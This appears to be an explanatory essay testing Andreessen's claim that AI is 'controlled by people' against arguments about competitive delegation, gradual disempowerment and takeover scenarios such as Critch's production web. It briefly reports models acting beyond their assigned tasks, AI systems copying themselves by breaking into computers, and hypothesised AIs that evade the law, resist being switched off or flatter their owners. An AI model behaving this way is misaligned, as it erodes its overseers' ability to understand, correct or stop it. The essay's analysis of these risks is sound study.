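# "AI is owned and controlled by people" and the argument from competitive pressure

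## What does it mean to say that people own and control AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing code, sorting job applications or answering customer complaints. Much of the public argument about its dangers is about control, meaning whether people will still decide what these systems do once the systems become very capable. One common reassurance is that AI is a product, like a car or a database. Companies build it, other people buy it, and every copy runs on a computer that somebody owns. Critics mostly accept that people own AI but doubt that ownership brings control.

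Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a well-known version of this reassurance in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website on 6 June 2023. Near the start, he describes AI as a computer program and adds that it "is owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Later, answering the fear that AI will exterminate humanity, he writes that it is math, code and computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people".

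### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen sorts the fears about AI into five: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, deepen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. His reply to the first runs roughly like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers.
2. Evolution did not prime it to fight for survival, as it primed animals and people.
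3. AI is not alive, so it has no wants or goals of its own.
4. People build it, own it, use it and control it.
5. Therefore AI will not decide to kill us.

He calls the opposite view a "category error" and says that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

This is a reasonable argument against the film scenario in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers, since something that wants nothing cannot decide to kill anyone. The weak step is the one to premise 3. Evolution produces things that pursue goals, but other processes may do so too. When a company trains an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) to get jobs done, the result behaves as if it had a goal, whether or not it is alive. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, had both disclosed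 in July that some of their models acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them. That is far from deciding to kill anyone, but it does count against premise 4 if "controlled by people" means that AI does only what people ask of it.

But even if no AI ever disobeys anyone, an owner can still decide to let it run the warehouse, then the purchasing, then the budget, and the five steps don't cover that. Premise 4, written in the present tense, describes how things stood in 2023. Andreessen doesn't explain what would keep it true as AI takes over more of the work.

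More recent reassurances have the same gap. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. That is close to Andreessen's fifth risk, and it also requires someone who intends harm. Andreessen also complains that believers in killer AI offer no testable hypothesis. The worry that owners will hand over decisions is easier to test, since one can at least try to count the decisions that people used to approve and no longer do.

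### Owning a thing and controlling it

People often own things without having much control over them, and they usually accept this. Someone who holds shares in a supermarket chain, for example, owns part of it and can sell the shares, collect dividends and vote at the annual meeting. But she doesn't know which suppliers the chain dropped today or what it charged for milk, and if she disliked those decisions, she could do little about them before the next meeting.

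*Legal ownership* is the recognised right to use, sell or switch off an AI system and to receive what it earns. *Effective control* is the practical ability to understand what the system does, change it, and take back decision-making from it without unbearable losses or disruption. An owner can lack effective control. For example, an insurer might use an AI system to settle its claims and, over three years, let its claims staff go. The insurer owns the system and can switch it off at any time, but it would then have thousands of open claims and nobody who knows how to settle them.

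The shareholder's case also supports Andreessen's view. It matters little that she doesn't know what the chain did today, because she and the other shareholders can vote out the directors, go to court over fraud, and hire other managers who know how to run supermarkets. Institutions like these give owners a good deal of control, though at a distance. The owners of AI systems will have some of the same protections, but they may not be able to find other managers. Once a firm no longer employs anybody who can do the work, and perhaps nobody else does either, it can only replace one AI system with another.

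*Delegation* means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that a person used to take or approve. How much a firm delegates is separate from how capable the system is. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives an example from banking: a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because someone else decides who may sign and keeps a register. Neely, a business adviser, thinks that most firms deploying AI have no such register and settle ability and authority together "with a single click". He offers no survey as evidence for this, but the distinction is useful.

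*Competitive pressure* is the prospect of losing customers, money, power or security to a rival who delegates more. It applies to states and armies as well as firms. Under this pressure, an owner may delegate a decision she would rather keep.

### What the essay says about speed

Andreessen favors competition in the second half of the a16z essay. He first uses it to answer the fear of inequality. The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many customers as possible, he argues, so AI companies will "compete furiously" to put their products in everyone's hands. He then says the single greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to spread that model abroad. In response, he wants the United States and its allies to push AI into the economy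 and the rest of society "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

Andreessen does urge the rapid, competitive adoption that the critics worry about, and he does so for the reason they would predict, because a rival will otherwise get ahead. Guzman reports that he wants companies free to build AI as quickly and aggressively as they wish, and quotes his closing words on China, "We win, they lose". Guzman also notes that AI is core to many of the startups in which Andreessen invests. This financial interest is relevant, but it doesn't show whether his arguments are right. Andreessen himself, after disparaging his opponents' motives, says that their arguments still have to be considered on their merits.

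Andreessen does not urge anybody to give up control. The AI he has in mind makes people more capable, and a firm can in principle adopt it quickly and still approve every decision. The dispute is over whether that firm can keep up with a rival that has stopped doing so, and Andreessen does not address this. He comes closest when he imagines machines replacing all existing human labour, but he treats this as a question of prices, demand and new industries, and expects a boom. He does not discuss who would make the decisions in those industries.

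Arguing against a ban, he writes that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, and that stopping it would take something like a world government monitoring every computer. On this view, each AI system has an owner who controls it, but nobody controls how far AI spreads. These two claims are consistent, but "controlled by people" is then true of each individual system, while the critics are worried about what all the owners do together.

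Given the essay's comparison of AI to a toaster, its most surprising sentence comes in a passage about censorship: "AI is highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world." Andreessen concludes that the rules for how AI may operate will matter perhaps more than anything ever has, and he fears that a small group will write them. He is worried about *concentration of power*, in which a few people keep control of AI and most people lose theirs. Even then, it would still be true that people own and control AI. But if AI does become such a layer, an owner who cannot understand or correct it will have lost control of much more than an appliance.

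In a February 2026 episode of his firm's podcast, Andreessen discussed what is at stake if America does not win the AI race (The a16z Show, *Marc Andreessen*, 2026). In an April conversation, according to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", given the messy reality of eight billion people. In May, he discussed AI agents with Rogan and said that AI augments human thought more than it replaces it (Andreessen and Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, 2026). On the same podcast, he said that AI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board, about three months earlier (Hale, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, 2026). In late June, he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress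 are institutional, such as regulation and policy choices (Andreessen and Girishankar, *Beyond P(doom)*, 2026).

Andreessen's estimate of what AI can do has clearly gone up, while his optimism and his concern about the race against China have stayed. None of these summaries and reports mentions him discussing ownership or control again, so they don't show whether he still holds his 2023 claim or would word it the same way. If human-level AI has arrived, "like any other technology" is harder to defend. His April remark lends the phrase some support, though, because institutions that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to delegate to it, which gives people time to notice what they are handing over. But Andreessen sees much of that slowness as a barrier to remove.

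### Control as something to secure

Other people who run AI companies write about control as something they have yet to achieve. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft set of rules for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the draft aims to keep "meaningful control" in human hands. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. The company expects AI systems to surpass human performance in most tasks within the next decade. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes its view that containing, controlling and aligning them is "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern across the industry.

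A defender of Andreessen can fairly reply that writing such rules is how people control a technology, just as cars have brakes as well as owners. That seems right, but then control comes from the engineering, and ownership alone is not enough. Reuters also describes the draft as a code for Microsoft's in-house AI. How much a customer should hand over to a model in the first place is a separate question.

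In October, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed that companies that use advanced AI models treat every one as an insider risk, the way a bank treats an employee with access to the vault. Even an honest employee with that much access can make a mistake or be exploited by an attacker. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes his reasoning. Engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but they cannot trace a current model's behaviour to its training data or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). Companies still give these models sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions".

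In practice this means that the limits on what a model can reach and do sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. Nadella's phrase is that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He lists seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that a human can read.
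- Companies should test whole systems continually, including against failures and attacks.
- Each company should decide for itself what a model may access and do.
- Audits should not rely on the model under review.
- An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.
- When a system fails or somebody compromises it, the company should tell those affected.

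Under the definition of effective control, most of this helps people understand and stop AI systems, but it does less to reduce the cost of taking decisions back. The insurer with no claims staff could install Nadella's emergency brake and find it too expensive to use, especially while its competitors' systems keep running. His first principle helps somewhat, because a firm with several models can drop one and so depends less on any single supplier, but it still depends just as much on AI.

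In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that people should "surrender human free will", after the news site Axios reported that some people inside the company think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". A firm or state risks losing efficiency and security to a rival that delegates more. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, says the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more of the work, analysis and decision-making on their own. A company can oppose government by machines and still delegate a little more to them each year.

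An *aligned AI* is one that does what its own user or owner wants, though Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean the effort to restrict what AI may say. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Some of the critics think it could happen even if every AI were aligned. Their thesis is that competitive pressure can lead firms and states to delegate one decision after another to AI, until legal ownership of AI no longer brings effective control of it. Dan Hendrycks, Andrew Critch, Jan Kulveit and their co-authors have developed different versions of this thesis, which doesn't require that anyone intend the outcome or that any AI be malicious.

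## Why would competitors give up control they want to keep?

An owner who wants to keep control of her AI can still give up that control if each step looks sensible when she takes it. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, describes how that could happen in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He labels the story speculative and hypothetical.

The handover of control begins with work that AI already helps with, such as writing emails. At first people check the output carefully. After months or years without an error that needs correcting, the firm drops the checks to save money. The instructions also get vaguer. In Hendrycks's example, a company has spent a year giving its AI detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants, and realises that it would be quicker to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. An AI with such an open-ended goal needs the means to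 pursue it, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to competitors that hand over more control.

Dropping the checks is the least careful step. A year without errors is decent evidence of how the AI handles ordinary cases when it has detailed instructions and somebody is watching, but poor evidence of how it will handle rare cases or what it will do with a vague goal and a bank account. A manager who has to cut costs may accept that evidence anyway, especially if a rival already has. The rivals matter most, because without them a cautious firm could keep its reviewers and live with somewhat higher costs.

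### Two firms

Hendrycks doesn't put numbers on this pressure, but an invented example shows how it works. Two firms sell the same service. Each can either pay people to review its AI's decisions or delegate those decisions to the AI entirely. Their profits are as follows:

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A reviews | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
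| Firm A delegates | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B reviews, A earns 3 by reviewing and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A earns 1 by reviewing and 2 by delegating. So A earns more by delegating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both delegate, and each earns 2 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

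Both firms might end up poorer because they cut prices to win each other's customers, which passes the savings on to the customers, while both lose the staff who understood the work. The assumption that both end up poorer could be wrong. If two delegating firms earned 5 each, both would delegate and be glad they did. Control would still pass to the AI, but competition would not have forced the owners into something they regretted.

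Real firms also compete year after year, so they can sometimes agree on a standard and punish whoever breaks it. This gets harder as the number of firms grows, and a newcomer may never have agreed to the standard.

The payoffs so far assume that delegation carries no risk. If it does, each delegating firm bears an expected cost L, which is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by what the firm would then lose in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A firm that delegates alone earns 4 − L, and two firms that both delegate earn 2 − L each. Delegating still beats reviewing when L is below 1, because 4 − L is then more than 3 and 2 − L is more than 1. When L is above 1, reviewing earns more whatever the rival does, so competition favours the firm that keeps people reviewing. The firms do worst when L is just under 1. At 0.9, for example, both still delegate, and each earns only 1.1.

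### Does careless delegation pay?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in effect that L is often above 1 and that regulators can raise it above 1 when it isn't. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that people will stay in control mostly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They accept that races to cut safety are extremely common in the history of industry, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each case, they say, companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the race stopped once regulation made the companies bear them.

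Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. By their account, Waymo has a strong safety culture, deployed its cars conservatively and has the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively and did worse on safety. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and, when they wrote, was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They think that safety helped cause these results. They leave Tesla's case open, because it has also been aggressive and was still facing lawsuits and regulators.

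Four companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. A crash is easy to see and to blame on the company, so L is high. However, Waymo, the company that won, had still delegated the driving to an AI, though it had done so carefully. The case is good evidence that a market can punish careless delegation, but it doesn't show that a market will reward a firm for keeping people in charge of decisions.

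Narayanan and Kapoor also give an opposite case, social media. Companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on such recommendations. Many people blame these systems for harm to society, but a particular harm is very hard to trace to a particular feed, the research is still contested, and regulators have been slow. In the terms of the example, L stayed low because the companies paid for little of whatever harm they did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

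They also concede that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person has to approve every action an AI takes. In that case, they write, either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. This is very close to what Hendrycks predicts. They avoid his conclusion by denying that control requires a person to approve every action, and they propose less demanding methods. Besides audits and limits on access, which are also on Nadella's list, they suggest monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that stop a system once it crosses a safety limit, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done.

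They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control. If so, firms would keep some staff who understand their systems, unlike the insurer that let its claims staff go. But monitoring also costs money, so a firm that does less of it will have lower costs than its rivals. Whether it can do this without bad consequences again depends on L.

The first of two problems with relying on L is that it leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a firm's failures do 2 units of expected damage, of which the firm pays for 0.8 and its customers and neighbours bear the rest. With L at 0.8, the firm delegates. If a liability law then makes it pay for all of the damage, L rises to 2 and the firm goes back to human review. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this remedy, and it works in this example.

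The other problem is that L falls as AI gets more reliable. Suppose the same firm's AI improves until the expected damage is only 0.9. The firm now delegates again, with the liability law still in force, and a safety regulator has little reason to object, because the system is safer. But L includes only accidents, not the loss of people who could take the decisions back. Hendrycks's firms drop their checks after a long run without errors, so an argument about error-prone AI doesn't apply to them.

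Hendrycks thinks developers have already given up some control in this way. Engineers could read the rules in Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but the reasons for its moves are much harder to see. Developers accepted this loss of understanding in exchange for better performance.

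The two sides partly agree on what governments should do. Hendrycks also wants regulation, modelled on how the US aviation authority approves new aircraft, and he credits that system with a 95% fall in deaths on US commercial flights over 20 years. He says aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that they followed accidents, and he wants AI rules to be in place before accidents happen. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulators could be too late if firms adopt AI very quickly, though in 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

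They see less reason for countries to race each other, because a country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, though nuclear weapons did. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving autonomous weapons more freedom carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. He thinks rational leaders might take the 10% risk. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms control is not ready for such systems, partly because inspectors can measure the radiation from a warhead but have no comparable test for what an AI will do.

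### Does competition breed selfish AI?

Hendrycks also thinks that competition will favour AIs with selfish traits, and that these AIs will take more control than anybody meant to give them. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI to spread at the expense of others, which, as with a parasite, requires no intent. If he is right, selection would shape AI from now on, so it would matter little that AI did not evolve to fight for survival. Andreessen says that it did not, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues the same of today's language models.

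He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. *Variation*: individuals differ from one another.
2. *Inheritance*, which Hendrycks calls retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. *Differences in fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

AI meets all three conditions. Companies use many different systems, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and the systems that work well get more users and more imitators. But web browsers also meet the conditions. Hendrycks himself describes how Google Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out, and nobody thinks this made Chrome selfish. To get from the three conditions to selfishness, he has to show that selfish AIs would spread faster than others.

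He gives several reasons why they might. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an AI with the rule "don't break the law", and will sometimes do better for its owner. A firm is more likely to keep an AI if switching it off would seriously disrupt daily operations than if it is simple to switch off. And an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

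Hendrycks supports the general argument with the Price equation, a formula for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies match their originals exactly, it comes down to this:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

Here z could be how selfish an AI is, and w how many copies or successors it leaves. Their covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if more selfish AIs tend to leave more successors and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but they don't determine the sign of this covariance, which depends on what gets an AI copied.

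In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say that Hendrycks shifts from one meaning of natural selection to another. Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including a breeder's choice of which dogs to mate, but blind selection, where nobody is choosing, is the kind that tends to produce selfish creatures. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but they think the difference is crucial for predicting what AIs will be like.

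Boudry and Friederich's alternative model is domestication, in which people control which individuals reproduce. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Buyers with some foresight will usually want an AI that does as they ask, so selection may well favour docility. Competition need not prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, and nuclear power also grew safer despite early predictions that commercial pressure would lower its standards. But both industries were strictly regulated, and Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well.

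They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AIs to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion under one condition. If AIs came to reproduce without human supervision, or "go feral", and competed with each other over many generations, selfish and dominant AIs would be a grave danger.

Domestication seems to be the better description of how companies produce AI today, but it is a stronger objection to some of Hendrycks's examples than to others. A buyer has no reason to want an AI that seizes power from him, but he may well want one that discreetly breaks the law for him. Such an AI would be docile towards its owner and harmful to everyone else. An AI that is hard to switch off can also stay in use even though nobody chose it for that trait.

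In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They objected to the comparison with domestic animals. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published its weights, which means many people do the selecting, and some of them will want an AI that holds users' attention or gets past filters. They also pointed out that farmers didn't breed cows for intelligence, whereas AI companies are selecting for the ability that lets people control other species.

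In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages, and he argued that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will turn out selfish. Chess programs have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He added that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it, so the trait is a disadvantage. He thinks some AIs will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice, but he compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have held in check for decades without eliminating them. Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

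In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited Hendrycks in *Reply to Boudry* to support their view that breeding can go wrong even when people are in charge. Testers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure, and making an AI more useful can make it less controllable. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They said that evolution had not produced this ability, but that the ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders had always judged animals by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

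Boudry is right that breeders managed without knowing genetics, but they also got whatever other traits came with the ones they could see. He describes today's AIs as so obedient that they are annoyingly sycophantic, and takes this as a sign of domestication. Hendrycks had listed the same trait among the bad ones that selection could favour, because people reward an AI for saying what they already believe. An AI that flatters its owner isn't trying to dominate her, but she will understand less of what it is doing.

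Boudry and Friederich still make the stronger case about selfishness. Hendrycks shows that selection will act on AI and might sometimes favor selfish traits, but not that it would usually favor them while people decide which AIs to keep. The experiments on self-copying make the feral case more plausible, though copying is far short of many generations of competition in the wild.

None of this removes the pressure on the two firms to give up control. Their profits depend on what delegation saves and what failures cost, so the example works the same way whether the AI is selfish, docile or has no wants at all. If buyers succeed in breeding obedient, dependable AI, L falls, and either firm will find it harder to justify paying for human review.

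## If every AI obeys its owner, do people stay in control?

Some critics think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader, described how this could happen in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

### The Production Web

In Critch's story, software companies start selling a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. The most automated firms make deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robot-built goods. Eventually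 this network, the production web, needs nothing from companies outside it. The human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap.

By now the board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them satisfied. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed when customers are getting so much for so little. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Industry then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

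Critch tells the story three times, with different details but the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result no matter who takes each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Critch thinks that fixing or shutting down a single AI system or company might likewise change little, and that reducing the competitive pressure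 could do more.

Three versions by the same author show that the outcome is easy to imagine, but not that it is likely. All three rest on the assumptions that less automated firms fall behind and that governments fail to step in. If both assumptions hold, the order of events probably doesn't matter much. It is less clear why firms that do what their owners want would use up their owners' drinking water.

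### What would an obedient chief executive do?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments. He accepted that competition would lead firms to automate fully and invest very efficiently, but said this doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He argued that a firm aligned with its shareholders would join the same network, produce just as much and then use its wealth as the shareholders wished. He asked why the firm's automated chief executive, if it saw a catastrophe coming, wouldn't explain this to the board.

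Critch answered that the board would already have told it not to. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway, and so loses control by giving an instruction that the AI obeys. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they have no agreement, partly, Critch says, because of antitrust law. The two-firm example works the same way, with human reviewers instead of board meetings.

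Christiano replied that an AI isn't aligned at all if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what she really wants. He counts that as a standard case of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an AI only if small errors multiply and nothing corrects them. An AI would behave differently if it looked for its own drift and reported it.

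Christiano seems right about the final stage of the scenario. No board wants people to run out of oxygen, and an AI that foresees this and carries on isn't doing what its owners want. Critch's account of the earlier stages is more convincing. A board wants both to beat its rivals and to know what its own company is doing, and under pressure it may accept knowing less in order to compete. After a few years of this, it could lose effective control of the company, even if nobody has died.

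Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought governments would prevent the worst outcome. He expected their own aligned AI advisers to warn leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die, and he thought a handful of great powers would be enough to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years or so.

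Good advice also helps only people who ask for it and follow it. In a later discussion, Steven Byrnes gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the best economists about price controls in Venezuela. Chávez either didn't ask or didn't act on the answer, and Byrnes saw no reason to think he would have behaved differently with AI advisers.

### Why institutions serve people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about whole economies, states and cultures. It argues that these serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people to do the work and the thinking, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, able and fairly content. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.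 If AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for almost every role, economies and states will no longer need people in this way, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect votes and purchases to lose much of their force too.

Taxation shows how this could happen. A state funded by taxes on wages loses money when its citizens are too ill, too badly educated or too angry to work. As AI replaces workers, wages shrink, the profits of automated firms grow, and the state taxes those profits instead. Suppose a state collects 80 from wages and 20 from profits, and a general strike stops half of all human work. Ignoring any effect on profits, the state loses 40 of its 100. A generation later, it collects 10 from wages and 190 from profits. The same strike now costs it 5 out of 200, so it has much less reason to give the strikers what they want.

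The closest present-day comparison in the paper is with rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their people. Many of these states give citizens little say in government, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The paper also argues that each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion. A state with powerful AI can influence what its citizens read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. So people who try to use the state to protect their incomes may already have lost much of their influence over it.

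Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxes are the main reason governments need their people. He thinks ordinary people matter to governments because they can strike or rebel, and because governments need them to work and fight. This version of the argument is probably stronger, since many people who pay little tax today still have a vote that politicians compete for. But it makes the forecast depend on how far AI replaces soldiers and police as well as office workers. People who lost their wages would also still have elections, and could demand a tax on AI profits and a share of the proceeds. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself proposes a tax of this kind. It is unclear whether elections would still influence governments once voters had nothing else to bargain with.

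The paper distinguishes *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of wealth and influence falls, though they may live better than before. In the absolute case, they lose the means to secure what they need, eventually perhaps even food. The paper warns that relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources that AI systems could put to other uses.

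Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that feeding people would ever be a large expense. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he put the present cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output, a share that would shrink as AI made the economy grow. Another commenter objected that this is a low standard, and that the pressure comes from companies competing with one another. Suppose a human worker costs $5,000 a month and the same money buys five automated ones. For $10,000 a month, a company with one human has six workers and a company with none has ten, so investors will choose the company with none. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might lose their jobs, but denied that owners would lose control or find it expensive to keep everyone else alive.

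### Two teams

David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, used a simple model to argue that people would lose control. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI, with the people in charge at the start. Every week, each team decides whether its people should stay in charge. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for as much power as possible *provided that its people are sure to stay in charge*. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that Team A survives but its people lose power.

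Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and then changed the set-up to make it more realistic. A and B become two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 months (B is three months behind) to +3 months. He then considered two cases:

- *Alignment is solved.* B's AI can pursue power in the same way as A's while leaving it to B's people to decide what the resources are eventually for. Keeping those people safe costs very little, so B wins almost half the time.
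- *Alignment isn't solved.* B stops for a month to work on it, with a 1/2 chance of success. To stay ahead despite the delay, B needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in 2 of the 6 months in the range. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

A fall from 1/2 to 1/6 is serious, but Greenblatt blames it on the failure to align AI, not on competition between owners of obedient AI. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, partly agrees. He accepts that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for whoever they serve.

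Greenblatt thought his real disagreement with Krueger was over whether staying in control requires a one-time sacrifice of power or a continuing one. If B gives up 10% of its power once and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 90% of A's power. If it instead falls behind by 1% every week, it drops to half of A's power after 69 weeks and a tenth after about 230.

Krueger thinks that even if AI systems are aligned, getting good evidence of it will continue to take a lot of resources, and teams that skip the evidence will move faster. He imagines an obedient AI telling its owner that it can build a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned but will win if it is. The owner may say yes. If she accepts ten such offers in a row, and the risks are independent, her chance of still having an aligned AI is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though no AI has disobeyed her.

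A continuing cost can still be very small. In the exchange with Critch, Christiano compared an owner who saves 95% of her income with a world that saves 99%. He said her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his argument. Christiano thought people who save less were more likely to lose out through insecure property or war between blocs.

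So Krueger's prediction follows from his model only if B has to give up something substantial again and again to stay in charge. Board meetings and checks on each new system seem to meet this condition, since a firm that replaces its AI every few months has to keep repeating them. Greenblatt's reply depends on AI that can do most of this checking and that its owner has good reason to trust. He may well be right about such AI, but it has to be aligned in a stronger sense than following the latest instruction.

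### Who keeps the profits?

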